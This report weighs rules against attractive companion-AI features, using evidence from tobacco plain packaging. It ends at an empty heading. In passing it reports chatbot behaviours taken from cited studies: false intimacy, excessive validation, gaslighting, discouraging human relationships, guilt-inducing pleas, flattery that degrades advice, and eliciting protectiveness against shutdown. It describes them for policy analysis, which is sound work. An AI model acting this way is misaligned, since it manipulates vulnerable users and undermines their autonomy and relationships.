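# Regulating the attractiveness of companion AI: what the evidence on plain packaging shows

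## Companion AI, harmful attachment and plain packaging

Companion AIs are chatbots sold or used mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support, such as Replika and Character.AI. People can grow attached to them, and some of these attachments are harmful. Lawmakers have begun to restrict the features that make chatbots attractive, such as simulated feelings, flattery and memory of personal matters, and rules in New York and China already go some way towards this. No one appears to have tested such a rule in a trial. Plain packaging of cigarettes is an older precedent from public health. Australia has required all cigarette packs to share one drab design since December 2012, and researchers have studied the policy for more than a decade.

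### Companions and assistants

Assistants, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are general-purpose chatbots built to answer questions and help with tasks. Their advertising distinguishes them fairly clearly from companion AI, but the difference is much less clear in how people use them.

The most cautious figures come from a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, described in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Searching for information was the most common use of chatbots, at 42% of adults. Only 4% said they used a chatbot for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), but 10% used one for emotional support or advice. Among adults under 30, one in five did so, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Silberling (2026), in *About 12% of U.S. teens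 turn to AI for emotional support*, reported an earlier Pew finding that 12% of US teens used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation.

Broader questions produce much larger numbers. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) puts emotional or social use at 27% of US adults who are online. YouGov interviewed 4,000 adults in May for the Elon study and drew from them a sample of 1,000 regular AI users, according to the South Korean journalist 김 (2026) in *사람보다 네가 더 좋아"…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대*. The chatbots were assistants like ChatGPT and Gemini, yet some respondents called theirs a "friend" or "companion". Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 young people in several parts of the world, and 33% said they had an AI companion, according to Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026).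 The highest figure comes from the American Psychological Association, which found that 49% of AI users talk to the software as they would to a friend, according to the Russian newspaper Век's *Почти половина пользователей ИИ обсуждают с ним личную жизнь* (2026).

Most of the spread from 4% to 49% probably comes from differences in how the questions were worded and who was sampled. Pew counted all adults, including those who never use a chatbot, while the psychologists counted only AI users. People may also avoid the word "companionship" even when they talk to an assistant about their divorce every evening. The surveys consistently show that a good deal of companion-like use takes place on assistants.

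A law that covers only products sold as companions would miss people who confide in an assistant, while one that covers every chatbot capable of a warm conversation would include homework helpers and customer service bots. Lawmakers can avoid some of this difficulty by regulating features instead of product types, but the rule would then apply to many people who have no attachment to a chatbot.

### Harmful attachment and its measures

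Harmful attachment is an emotional bond with a chatbot that the user struggles to control, or that damages the user's wellbeing or human relationships. Someone who tries to quit every week and fails meets this definition even if they keep their job and friends, as does someone who has no wish to quit but has stopped seeing other people.

Ordinary fondness meets neither condition. People give their chatbots names, look forward to talking to them and feel annoyed when the service goes down. Some of this does them good. Half of the people in the Elon survey who used chatbots in a personal way said that talking to the AI made them feel better when they were stressed or upset, 김 reports. Having an AI companion also doesn't mean having nobody else. About 93% of the young people in Gallup's survey had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if all of the other 7% or so had an AI companion,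 roughly four in five of the companion users would still have such a friendship.

Heavy use differs from harmful attachment. A programmer may use an assistant for nine hours a day and feel no attachment to it. Talking to a companion for twenty minutes a night can be harmful if it has replaced every phone call to a sister. A rule that reduced hours of use would therefore not necessarily reduce harm, although hours are a tempting proxy for attachment because companies can log them easily.

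Researchers therefore rely on questionnaires, most of which they have borrowed from other fields:

- **Emotional dependence.** The Affective Dependence Scale has nine items. Psychologists wrote it for people who depend too heavily on another person, typically a partner, and chatbot researchers adapt it by putting the chatbot in the partner's place.
- **Problematic use.** The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale has eleven items and covers the familiar signs of compulsive behaviour, such as trouble cutting down.
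- **Loneliness.** The UCLA Loneliness Scale is much older than chatbots. Its eight-item version includes "I lack companionship" and, scored in reverse, "I can find companionship when I want it".

The last item shows how an old instrument can mismeasure loneliness in users of companion AI. A devoted user might agree with it because of the chatbot, and would then score as less lonely without having met anyone. Loneliness is also a poor measure of attachment, since lonely people may seek out chatbots, and a high score may therefore predate the attachment rather than result from it.

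The dependence and problematic-use scales come closer to measuring harmful attachment, but they yield an average on a five-point scale, with no agreed score above which a bond with a chatbot counts as harmful. The main diagnostic manuals list no such disorder. A study can therefore show that a chatbot's design moved the average by a fraction of a point without showing whether anyone's attachment became harmful. Usage surveys do not fill this gap, because they record what people use chatbots for, not whether people can control their use or are harmed by it. The prevalence of harmful attachment, meaning the share of people who have it at a given time, remains poorly known.

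### What plain packaging removed, left and added

By 2011 Australia had already banned most tobacco advertising, and the pack was one of the last places where a cigarette company could still promote its brand. The Australian Government's *Post-Implementation Review* (2016) quotes a 1994 marketing presentation in which Philip Morris said that, without other marketing, packaging was "the sole communicator of our brand essence".

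With the *Tobacco Plain Packaging Act 2011* (Office of Parliamentary Counsel, 2011), Parliament wanted fewer people to take up smoking, more to quit and fewer to relapse. It planned to achieve this by regulating how tobacco looks, so as to "reduce the appeal of tobacco products to consumers", make health warnings more effective and stop packs from misleading people about harm. Reducing appeal was thus a means of reducing smoking, and a policy can make tobacco less appealing without changing how much people smoke.

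The *Tobacco Plain Packaging Regulations 2011* (Office of Parliamentary Counsel, 2011) set out the detailed specifications. Manufacturers had to comply from 1 October 2012 and shops from 1 December. Together with a separate standard on warnings, the rules changed cigarette packs as follows.

| Element | Rule from 1 December 2012 |
|---|---|
| Outer colour | Pantone 448C, a drab dark brown, with a matt finish |
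| Logos and brand imagery | Banned on the pack and on the cigarette |
| Shape | Rigid rectangular cardboard box with a flip-top lid and no embossing |
| Novelties | No promotional scents or sounds, scratch panels or inks that change after sale |
| Brand name | Allowed once each on the front, top and bottom, in grey Lucida Sans of at most 14 points |
| Variant name | Allowed below the brand name, at most 10 points |
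| Look of the cigarette | White paper, with or without an imitation cork tip |
| Tobacco, nicotine and flavour | Unchanged |
| Graphic health warnings | 75% of the front and 90% of the back |

The government hired the research company GfK Bluemoon to find the combination of colour and typeface that would make packs least attractive and the warnings most noticeable. Drab dark brown did best in its market tests.

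The features the law left alone matter as much for the comparison with chatbots. Smokers could still ask for a brand by name, and the cigarettes tasted the same and delivered the same nicotine. Companies could also keep variant names and use them to hint at a milder smoke. Australia closed some of these gaps only in 2025. Tackling Indigenous Smoking's *Changes to Tobacco Products in Australia* (2025) lists the new prohibitions: menthol and other flavours, special filters, and words such as "smooth" or "gold" that suggest a safer product. These rules regulate the product itself, which the 2012 law hardly did.

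The larger warnings came from a separate legal instrument, and officials aligned its start date with that of the plain packaging law, according to the Australian Government's *Competition and Consumer (Tobacco) Information Standard 2011* (2011). Warnings already covered 90% of the back of cigarette packs and stayed at that size. The Canadian Cancer Society's *Cigarette Package Health Warnings* (2025) gives the average for front and back as 60% under Australia's 2006 rules and 82.5% from 2012, which implies that the front warning grew from about 30% to 75%. The Australian Government intended the two measures to work together. That was reasonable health policy, but Australian smoking figures after December 2012 reflect both changes, so they don't directly show the effect of plain packaging alone.

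Other countries followed, slowly at first. In October 2025 the Canadian Cancer Society counted 27 countries and jurisdictions that had adopted plain packaging, including Iceland and Syria, where it takes effect in 2027. Another three (Monaco, the Cook Islands and the Isle of Man) have plain packs in practice because they import them from neighbours with such a law, and 14 more were working on it. A month later the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, a US advocacy group, listed 29, adding Laos and Côte d'Ivoire, which had passed the necessary rules and then repeatedly postponed them. A few governments have gone beyond tobacco. Israel applied plain packaging to e-cigarettes in 2020, and Denmark has since extended it to nicotine pouches.

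### Demarketing by sellers and by governments

Marketing scholars have a word for deliberate action to reduce demand for a product. Kotler and Levy (1971), in *Demarketing, yes, demarketing*, argued that a marketer's job is to regulate demand, which sometimes means discouraging customers, either all of them or a certain class, for a while or for good. They described three types:

- **General demarketing** shrinks total demand. Their examples include a London restaurant with 30 seats whose owners, tired of the crowds, raised prices and hired a doorman to turn people away.
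- **Selective demarketing** discourages only certain customers. A chatbot company that steers teenagers away from romantic role-play would be a modern case.
- **Ostensible demarketing** is a pretence. The seller appears to discourage buyers in order to make the product more desirable, as when promoters warn on the radio that a rock concert is almost sold out.

They also mentioned unintentional demarketing, in which a clumsy attempt to sell drives people away, but did not discuss it at length. Blythe, a later writer on marketing, called the scheme a good starting point that still lacks a rigorous definition of each type.

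The methods reverse those of ordinary marketing. A seller can advertise less, charge more, close outlets, make the product harder to obtain or lower its quality. In nearly all of Kotler and Levy's cases, though, the seller does this by choice and expects to gain in the long run. The public authorities in their examples also act like sellers. Officials in Bali wanted fewer and richer tourists so that the island would keep its charm, and Oregon welcomed visitors but discouraged them from settling.

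A government that demarkets cigarettes does not own the product, and the companies that do want to sell more of it. Unlike a restaurant owner who wants a quieter dining room, they have every reason to look for any appeal the law does not prohibit. *Resolving the jeopardies of consumer demand*, a later revision of the 1971 scheme, covers such cases by adding "protective" and "preventive" demarketing, which operate at the level of society instead of the single firm.

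Rules on chatbot features would be demarketing by government, and the companies would have similar reasons to resist. The likely targets are human-like cues, meaning anything in a chatbot's words, voice or looks that suggests a person with feelings or a relationship with the user; sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users even when that makes the chatbot's answers less accurate or its advice worse; and memory of personal matters. Plain packaging leaves the cigarette unchanged, but removing these features would change the product itself, because warmth is a large part of what many users of companion AI came for. Such rules might reduce harmful attachment, send users to another chatbot that still has the features, or make little difference to people already attached.

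## Theory: how removing appeal is meant to reduce harm

Lawmakers expect a rule that removes a feature from a chatbot to reduce harm through several intermediate steps, any of which can fail. Australia's plain packaging law also relied on intermediate steps. In its explanatory memorandum to the bill, the government expected the pack changes to help lower smoking rates only "in the long term", as part of a wider set of tobacco measures.

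### The causal chain

For chatbots, the chain runs from a feature to appeal, use, attachment and finally harm. A chatbot that remembers a user's bad week is more appealing than one that forgets it, so more people try it and more of them come back. Months of such conversations build an attachment, which becomes harmful for some users.

| Link | What must hold for a rule to work | How it could fail |
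|---|---|---|
| Feature to appeal | The feature accounts for a good part of the chatbot's appeal, and the law can define it | Companies add a similar feature that the law does not name |
| Appeal to use | People who like the chatbot less start less often or use it less | Habit or loneliness keeps them coming back |
| Use to attachment | The use that disappears is the kind that builds attachment | Casual users leave and attached users stay |
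| Attachment to harm | Weaker attachment means less harm | Users lose a source of support and find nothing better |

Because the effects multiply, a large change at the start of the chain can be small by the end. In a hypothetical example, a rule lowers appeal by 30%, every 10% fall in appeal cuts use by 3%, every 10% fall in use weakens attachment by 5%, and harm falls in proportion to attachment. Use then falls by 9%, and attachment and harm each fall by 4.5%. A researcher who measured only appeal would report a 30% drop, far more than the fall in harm.

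Tobacco researchers have mostly studied the early steps in the causal chain, which are easiest to measure. *Tobacco packaging design for reducing tobacco use* (McNeill, Gravely and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review published by Cochrane, covered 51 studies. Forty-five examined outcomes such as appeal and beliefs about harm. Only five measured smoking prevalence or consumption, and none measured how many people took up smoking, quit for good or relapsed. The most consistent finding was that plain packs were less appealing.

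How well the chain works also depends on how attached the user already is. A dull app store listing may put off someone who has never tried a companion, but it will hardly matter to someone who has talked to the same character every night for two years. If only casual users leave, average use falls while harmful attachment stays as common as before. The rule may still reduce harm later because fewer newcomers become attached, but a study lasting a few weeks would miss that effect.

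### Three groups of features

A rule's effect depends heavily on which features it removes.

| Group | Chatbot features | Nearest counterpart in cigarettes |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Name, avatar, advertising, store listing | Pack colour, logo, brand imagery |
| Conversation | Warmth, claimed feelings, flattery, memory of personal matters | Tobacco, nicotine, flavour |
| Prompts to return | Notifications, guilt at goodbye, relationship points | None on the pack; nicotine craving has a similar effect |

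Plain packaging changed only how tobacco products were presented. A close equivalent for companion AI would be a generic name, a grey icon and no advertisements promising love, with no change to the conversations. Users would notice a ban on warmth or claimed feelings in every message, so it is more like removing nicotine from cigarettes than changing the pack. Such a ban could do more to reduce attachment than plain packaging did to reduce smoking, but it could also remove more of what users value.

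Presentation can affect how people experience a product. McNeill and colleagues found that people generally thought tobacco from plain packs tasted worse, though only the pack had changed. A chatbot without a name or a face might likewise seem colder even if it used the same words.

The conversation offers many more ways to build a bond. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns* (Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes seven designs that benefit the product by exploiting people's impulse to form and tend relationships. It draws on interviews and diaries from people in romantic relationships with AI, the ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and test conversations on Character.AI. Five of the patterns belong to the conversation: false intimacy, excessive validation, provoked arguments, discouragement of human relationships, and gaslighting, in which the chatbot makes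 users doubt their own judgement. A sixth, endless coaxing to continue, is a prompt to return. Pleas for care, such as "Don't abandon me", fit both groups, so a company could give up notifications and still use the dialogue to draw users back.

One of their cases shows how little presentation can matter. A woman who used the assistant Claude for routine tasks asked it for an essay, and it added an acknowledgments section thanking "my human romantic partner". She took this as a confession of love, asked Claude about it and began a romantic relationship with it. Claude has no avatar and its maker does not sell it as a companion, so a rule on presentation would not have prevented the relationship.

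### Harm without appeal

The theory assumes that harmful features are also appealing, but this is not always so. The user whose companion kept saying "Don't abandon me" told Hiniker and colleagues that she disliked hearing it so often. Sometimes she comforted the chatbot, and at other times she made it generate a different reply and then felt bad for ignoring it. Removing such lines might both weaken attachment and make the chatbot more pleasant.

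Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, mapped several routes of this kind. Their diagram connects eight possible causes, including commercial incentives and training for engagement, to traits of the companion, and connects the traits to harms such as reduced autonomy and poorer human relationships. They discuss eighteen traits, four of them in detail, and offer the connections as hypotheses for others to test:

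- **No natural endpoint.** A companion does not age, move away or lose interest. The user has to end the relationship alone, and guilt may make that difficult.
- **High attachment anxiety.** A clingy or jealous companion may lead its user to see friends less in order to avoid upsetting it.
- **A tendency to arouse protectiveness.** A companion that expresses fear or suffering may lead its user to make sacrifices for it, or to resist shutting it down even when it is dangerous.
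- **Vulnerability to discontinuation.** The company may close the product, or change it so much that users grieve as if they had lost someone.

If the last hypothesis is right, a law that makes a company remove the warmth from an existing companion could itself cause the grief that Knox and colleagues describe. Applying the rule only to new accounts would avoid some of this grief, but it would not help people who are already attached.

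### Predicted side effects

When packs look alike, cigarette companies have fewer ways to compete other than on price. Cheaper cigarettes would encourage smoking and offset some of the loss of appeal. The book chapter *Tobacco industry arguments strategies and tactics* points out that shops already discount tobacco because they know it raises sales. Many chatbots are free up to a limit, so their makers might compete by allowing more free messages, which would remove one of the few restraints on use. One user told Hiniker and colleagues that arguments with a chatbot quickly used up the free allowance, after which she had to pay.

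Substitution is the more obvious risk. A smoker can switch to a cheaper brand, and a chatbot user can switch to a foreign app or to a model on a home computer. The most attached users have the strongest reason to look for a substitute. In *From Bans to Recalls*, a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, Bernstein (2026) argues that companies cannot solve the problem alone, because one that makes its chatbot less engaging loses users to those that don't. A law that binds every company would remove that disadvantage. To reach foreign companies, she suggests requiring Apple and Google to remove rule-breaking apps from their US app stores. She accepts that some people would still get round this. Substitution can also be beneficial if users turn to other people, but removing a feature does not in itself lead them to do so.

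Restricting something may also make people want it more, a response psychologists call reactance. A smoker might resent a drab pack, but a companion user's resentment could be more personal because the rule appears to hurt someone they care about. Knox and colleagues suggest that users who learn of limits on their companions may feel pressure to free them, possibly by removing safeguards.

Health warnings should stand out more on a pack with nothing else to look at. Eye-tracking studies in the review by McNeill and colleagues support this, although *Policy options for extending standardized tobacco packaging* cautions that a warning image becomes less effective over time. The chatbot equivalent of a health warning is a notice that the user is talking to software. A chatbot that claims to be lonely contradicts this notice, so banning chatbots from claiming feelings should make the notice more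 credible.

Notices that a chatbot is not human may still have little effect. Luria (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design*, points out that most users already know this. Hiniker and colleagues cite decades of research in which people responded socially to computers while insisting they knew they were dealing with machines. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank that opposes many of the proposed rules, is also doubtful. Its *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) compares the notices to cookie banners that people close without reading.

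### The policy arguments and their unproven links

Bernstein treats companion AI as a public health problem with three layers of harm. Chatbots lack safeguards against suicide, violence and sexual exploitation; their design creates dependence to hold users' attention; and they may replace the human contact through which people learn and keep social skills. US drug companies must prove that a product is safe before they sell it, and Bernstein wants companion AI companies to show likewise that their products do not foster excessive use or displace human relationships. For chatbots already on the market, she proposes recalls, which companies could carry out through software updates, as carmakers do for some defects. A recalled chatbot could return after a redesign.

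Her case is weakest where it links design features to attachment, and attachment to harm. She writes that human-like design and flattery together generate emotional dependence, but she cites a podcast episode for their combined effect. She also compares the health effects of lacking social connection to those of smoking fifteen cigarettes a day. That comparison is relevant to companion AI only if companions make people more isolated, and her evidence for this is early research that found loneliness among heavy users but some advantages of moderate use. Five months before her brief, Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) acknowledged that studies of the harms were "just emerging".

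Pre-market approval partly avoids this uncertainty, because companies would have to prove safety instead of regulators having to prove harm. Regulators would still need to decide how much dependence is too much, and researchers have not agreed on a threshold.

Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, proposes a milder remedy in which chatbots would not imitate people by default. She would remove the well-timed "hmm", the pretence of pausing for thought and any claim to enjoy the conversation. She thinks users need not lose much, because a companion can offer support without saying "I also feel that way sometimes". She cites robots that researchers deliberately made unlike humans, which helped people understand them as tools.

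However, understanding a robot's abilities may not stop people from growing attached to it. Luria's proposal would reduce attachment only if the bond comes from the chatbot's imitation of a person. Patience, attention and constant availability might be enough to create a bond, and her chatbots would keep all of these. Hiniker and colleagues report that people respond to even faint human-like cues, so fluent language alone may be enough. They therefore suggest a more radical design in which a changing team of chatbots serves each user, so that no single character becomes a partner. This would target attachment without making any one conversation colder.

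ITIF rejects the comparison with tobacco. It argues that every brand of cigarette contains the same dangerous compounds, while chatbots differ from one another, and that research has not shown chatbots to cause health harms on a similar scale. ITIF's *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025) also warns that bans would deprive young people of support at any hour, and some experiments find that companions relieve loneliness. ITIF says that removing flattery would take away the reason many people use chatbots.

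ITIF supports this last claim with a study in which users preferred flattering models even when the advice was bad. The study is good evidence that flattery appeals to users, but it doesn't show that they benefit from it. Knox and colleagues distinguish between what people want now and what they want on reflection. Their example is giving a cigarette to someone who craves one but is trying to quit. The differences between chatbots are also a reason to regulate features, since such a rule wouldn't affect chatbots that lack them.

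ITIF's argument that features are hard to define is stronger. The same remark can seem polite to one user and flattering to another. Even critics of companion AI disagree about particular sentences. Knox and colleagues suggest that a well-designed companion might say "Enjoy your time with friends! I'll be here when you get back." Hiniker and colleagues list "just come back whenever you can, I'll be here" among their examples of coaxing. A regulator would have to permit one and prohibit the other, or judge the whole conversation.

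The two sides are closest on prompts to return. ITIF's *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* (2025) called limits on reward systems much more reasonable than broad restrictions, and its 2026 paper objects to companions that become "sad" when a user fails to log in. ITIF would now rather let parents switch such features off than have the law prohibit them. Bernstein replies that children routinely get round parental controls, and ITIF makes the same complaint about bans. Parental controls would also do nothing for adults. Users would lose little from a rule against these prompts, because the conversation would stay the same. But the rule would reduce harmful attachment only if the prompts, rather than the conversation, keep attached users coming back.

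## Controlled experiments with cigarette packs

Researchers can give plain packs to some people and branded packs to others, then compare the groups. This separates the effect of the pack from the effects of tax rises, advertising campaigns and anything else that changes when a country tightens its tobacco laws. Most of these experiments only showed people pictures of packs and asked for their opinions. A few auctioned real cigarettes or had smokers carry plain packs for days or months. These experiments come closest to testing whether a less appealing pack changes how much people smoke.

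### Ratings of appeal

Stead, Moodie and colleagues (2013), in *Is Consumer Response to Plain/Standardised Tobacco Packaging Consistent with Framework Convention*, reviewed 25 quantitative studies conducted before any country had plain packs. Twenty-one of them measured how attractive people found the packs, and in all 21 people found plain packs less attractive than branded ones. In four studies the researchers removed the branding in stages, and the packs became less attractive the plainer they got. People also expected the cigarettes in a plain pack to be worse, even when it carried the same brand name.

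In a typical experiment, reported in *The potential impact of plain packaging of cigarette products*, White, Hammond and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 640 Brazilian women aged 16 to 26 to see one of three versions of the same ten packs: the original design, a version without colours and pictures, or a version that also lacked descriptive words such as "menthol". The women compared each pack with other brands on sale. Those who saw the branded packs rated an average of 6.0 of the ten as more appealing than other brands, compared with 4.3 for the plain packs and 3.4 for the plain packs without descriptions. The average number expected to taste better was 4.9 for the branded packs, 3.9 for the plain packs and 2.3 for those without descriptions, so the words affected expected taste more than the colours and pictures did. Australia's *Tobacco Plain Packaging Act 2011* left most such words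 on the pack.

Plain packaging does not always reduce appeal. More of the Brazilian women liked Marlboro Gold in the plain pack (40%) than in its branded white pack (23%). In *Will plain packaging of cigarettes achieve the expected*, a focus-group study of 72 medical students who had never seen plain packs before, most preferred them and called the minimalist design "elegant" or "charming".

The colour of a plain pack also affects how harmful people think it is. In a British survey covered by Stead and colleagues, smokers and young people thought plain white packs less harmful than branded ones, but thought plain brown packs at least as harmful. A plain pack in the wrong colour could therefore mislead people much as branding does.

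### Taste and expectation

Saudi Arabia introduced plain packs in August 2019, and within weeks many smokers were complaining that their cigarettes tasted different and made them cough. Rumours spread that the new cigarettes contained toxic chemicals. Manufacturers said they had not changed the contents, and chemical tests found nothing unusual, but the price of branded packs tripled and smuggling grew.

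BinDhim, Althumiri and colleagues (2021), in *Reporting of Differences in Taste Between Branded and Unbranded Cigarettes by Smokers*, tested the complaint by having 18 smokers wear virtual reality goggles and medical gloves, so that they could neither see nor properly feel the cigarettes. Each took about three puffs from each of six cigarettes, three branded and three from plain packs, in random order. Across the 108 tests, they could not tell the two kinds apart. They were right about whether a cigarette was their favourite brand only 47% of the time, no better than chance. Sixteen of the 18 had believed beforehand that the taste or contents had changed, and none believed it afterwards.

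The study had so few participants that it could have missed a small difference in taste, but probably not the extreme change that smokers described. Most likely, the new look led smokers to expect a worse cigarette, and that expectation made the cigarettes taste worse to them. The loss of branding was only part of what alarmed them, because the government had introduced more disturbing warning pictures at the same time, with no publicity campaign beforehand. One participant had concluded that the packs "must be counterfeit".

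Expectation can also improve a cigarette's taste. In *Influence of premium vs masked cigarette brand names on the experienced taste*, Skaczkowski, Durkin and colleagues (2018) gave 75 Australian smokers two identical cigarettes, one in a pack with a well-regarded brand name and one on a plain white dish. The smokers scored the named cigarette at 64 out of 100 for taste and the unnamed one at 59. They also found the named one less stale, but no less harsh. Their earlier expectations of a brand's quality predicted their rating of the named cigarette better than their rating of the unnamed one. The experiment took place more than two years after plain packaging began, so the brand name still had some effect even on a plain pack.

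### Attention to warnings

Eye-tracking equipment records where people look, which is more reliable than asking them what they noticed. In one experiment reviewed by Stead and colleagues, plain packs drew more eye movements to the health warning among non-smokers and weekly smokers, but daily smokers showed no clear difference. *Using Neuroscience to Inform Tobacco Control Policy*, a later review, reports that plain packs increased attention to warnings among both adolescent and adult non-smokers and occasional smokers. Shankleman, Sykes and colleagues (2015), in *Standardised (plain) cigarette packaging increases attention*, found the effect for both written and pictorial warnings.

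Looking at a warning is only a first step towards acting on it. Of the seven studies of warnings in the review by Stead and colleagues, four favoured plain packs and three found mixed results or no difference. Only two of the four favourable studies tested how well people remembered the warning. People viewing packs on a laboratory screen also have few distractions, and *Eye tracking applied to tobacco smoking* (Valsecchi and Codispoti, 2022) calls for more tests in natural conditions.

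### What people would choose and pay

At the end of the Brazilian survey, White and colleagues offered each woman a free pack from a choice of two branded and two plain ones. About 40% chose a branded pack, 12.5% chose a plain one and the rest declined. (The researchers never sent any cigarettes.)

Most smokers buy their cigarettes, though, so the price they will pay is a better measure of how much they value the branding. Thrasher, Rousu and colleagues (2011) held auctions with 404 adult smokers in four US states. The winners bought the cigarettes, and the rules gave bidders no reason to bid less than a pack was worth to them (Gendall, 2016). The average bid for a pack with a graphic warning was $3.11 with branding and $2.93 without it, a difference of 6%. Adding the picture to a written warning of the same size lowered bids by more, from $3.43 to $3.11.

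*Evaluating US smokers’ willingness to pay for different cigarette packaging designs* (Stone, Dimofte and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar figure from 287 daily smokers in California, who chose repeatedly between packs with different designs and prices. They needed a discount of about $0.39, or 5% of what they usually paid, to accept a blank pack, and about $3 to accept a plain pack with a large graphic warning. Some of the smokers then used blank or graphic packs for three months. The value they placed on blank packs hardly changed, but those whose packs showed a gangrenous foot came to mind the picture less. Plain design thus seems to have a small but lasting effect, while the effect of shocking images fades.

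### Smokers who used plain packs

*Young adult smokers' perceptions of plain packaging* (Moodie, MacKintosh and colleagues, 2011) reports a Scottish pilot study in which smokers aged 18 to 35 were asked to use plain brown packs for two weeks and their usual packs for another two. While using the plain packs, participants tended to feel worse about the pack and about smoking, and more often reported hiding the pack or forgoing a cigarette. But only 48 of the 140 participants completed all the questionnaires correctly, and they may have differed from the rest.

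Women had reacted most strongly in the pilot, so Moodie and MacKintosh (2013) recruited 301 young women who smoked daily, of whom 187 completed the study. The women used plain packs for one week and their own packs for another. With the plain packs, they reported smoking less, hiding the pack more and thinking more about quitting. They said they looked at the warnings more closely, but did not find them more noticeable or believable overall.

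These results depend on the women's own reports, and the women knew that the study was about packaging. They moved their own cigarettes into brown packs with an invented brand name, Kerrods. Because everyone around them still had branded packs, theirs attracted attention that they would not attract under a national law. Moodie, Bauld and colleagues (2014), in *Young women smokers’ response to using plain cigarette packaging*, interviewed 23 of the women, and 21 said that other people had reacted to the pack. Thirteen had hidden it, some to avoid questions about it. Five had felt embarrassed or strange at first but got used to the pack after a day or two. Seven thought it was no different from their usual one, and some of these said that addiction mattered more than packaging.

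*Effects of first exposure to plain cigarette packaging on smoking behaviour* (Maynard, Leonards and colleagues, 2015) reports a randomised trial that avoided several of these problems. It included 128 daily smokers with an average age of 21. Half received their usual British brand, and half the matching brand in a genuine Australian plain pack. For one day they smoked through a handheld monitor that recorded every puff, and they returned any leftover cigarettes. The researchers did not tell them that the pack mattered. The table gives the two primary outcomes, which the researchers had chosen in advance as the main test, and most of the secondary ones. The 95% confidence interval shows the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

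| Outcome | Branded pack | Plain pack | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Primary: smoking** | | | |
| Cigarettes smoked | 10.9 | 10.3 | −0.6 (−1.6 to +0.5) |
| Smoke inhaled per cigarette (mL) | 765 | 817 | +55 (−113 to +222) |
| **Secondary: opinions and reported behaviour** | | | |
| Rating of the pack (1–5) | 3.5 | 1.9 | −1.6 (−1.8 to −1.4) |
| Experience of using the pack (1–5) | 4.6 | 4.1 | −0.5 (−0.8 to −0.2) |
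| Impact of the health warning (1–5) | 3.9 | 4.4 | +0.5 (+0.2 to +0.8) |
| Experience of smoking (1–5) | 3.8 | 3.6 | −0.2 (−0.5 to +0.1) |
| Avoiding the pack, cutting down or thinking of quitting (0–8) | 2.1 | 2.2 | +0.1 (−0.5 to +0.7) |

The trial found no clear effect on its primary outcomes. The plain-pack group smoked about half a cigarette less but inhaled slightly more from each one, and chance could easily explain both differences. Maynard, Leonards and colleagues (2014) had predicted in their protocol, *Plain packaging of cigarettes and smoking behavior*, that this group would smoke fewer cigarettes and be exposed to less smoke.

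The trial could also have missed a worthwhile effect. Maynard and colleagues planned it to detect a 50 mL drop in the smoke inhaled per cigarette, assuming a standard deviation (a measure of how much smokers differ from one another) of 100 mL. Their results imply a standard deviation of more than 400 mL, so the trial was much less sensitive than planned. The interval for cigarettes smoked still includes a fall of about 15%, which would matter a great deal if it lasted.

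The two groups differed far more clearly in their opinions of the pack. Smokers with plain packs rated them much lower, liked using them less and found the warning more powerful. The warning on these Australian packs was also larger, so its greater impact may owe little to the plain design. Maynard and colleagues also used the Scottish studies' questions about hiding the pack, skipping cigarettes and thinking of quitting, but the two groups gave almost the same answers. Part of the Scottish effect may therefore have come from the packs looking strange or from participants knowing what the researchers were studying, although one day may also be too short for such changes to appear.

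A longer trial in California makes it less likely that short duration alone explains the lack of effect on smoking. Strong, Pierce and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers’ Cognitions*, randomly assigned daily smokers to three months of ordinary packs, blank packs or plain packs with large graphic warnings. The packs with graphic warnings, which closely resembled the Australian design, lowered smokers' opinion of their cigarettes and made them think more about quitting, but did not change how much they smoked or whether they quit. The trial enrolled only people with no plans to quit in the next month, who were probably among the hardest to influence.

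### Appeal and smoking compared

Plain packs affected appeal more strongly and more consistently than they affected smoking. In the trial by Maynard and colleagues, the two groups' ratings of the pack differed by more than two standard deviations, while the number of cigarettes they smoked differed by about a seventh of a standard deviation. Smokers themselves expect such a gap. In *Strengthening tobacco control policy*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2026) showed both kinds of pack to 1,256 smokers in Hong Kong. About 80% found the branded pack more attractive, but only 17% said that plain packs would reduce their intention to smoke.

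Some of the gap comes from what the researchers measured. People rating a pack are responding directly to what the experiment changed, whereas how much they smoke also depends on nicotine, routine and the people around them. The experiments show that appeal can fall a lot without a comparable fall in smoking, at least among people who are already dependent. They don't prove that plain packs leave smoking unchanged, because smoking is harder to measure precisely than appeal and a small trial can easily miss a modest effect.

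### Whether fewer people start

Plain packaging may have most of its effect on people who don't yet smoke, but the trials in which people used the packs excluded nonsmokers. Researchers can't give teenagers cigarettes to see who becomes addicted. Maynard and colleagues recruited only adult daily smokers for ethical reasons, and also excluded anyone planning to quit within six months.

Some evidence suggests that non-smokers and young people respond more strongly. In an Australian study of more than 1,000 people aged 11 to 49, reviewed by Stead and colleagues, non-smokers were more likely than smokers to call plain packs unattractive, as were those aged 11 to 17 compared with those aged 18 to 29. In Brazil, White and colleagues found that non-smokers were more likely than smokers to choose a branded pack over a plain one. Nearly four in ten non-smokers accepted the offer of free cigarettes,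 so the choice was not purely hypothetical for them.

But every woman in that study could choose between branded and plain packs, and a plain packaging law removes that choice. Someone who prefers branded packs might then accept plain ones or refuse cigarettes, and an experiment that offers both kinds cannot show which they would do. A few weeks with an unusual pack also cannot reproduce the effect on a teenager of growing up seeing friends and parents with only plain packs.

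## Population studies of plain packaging

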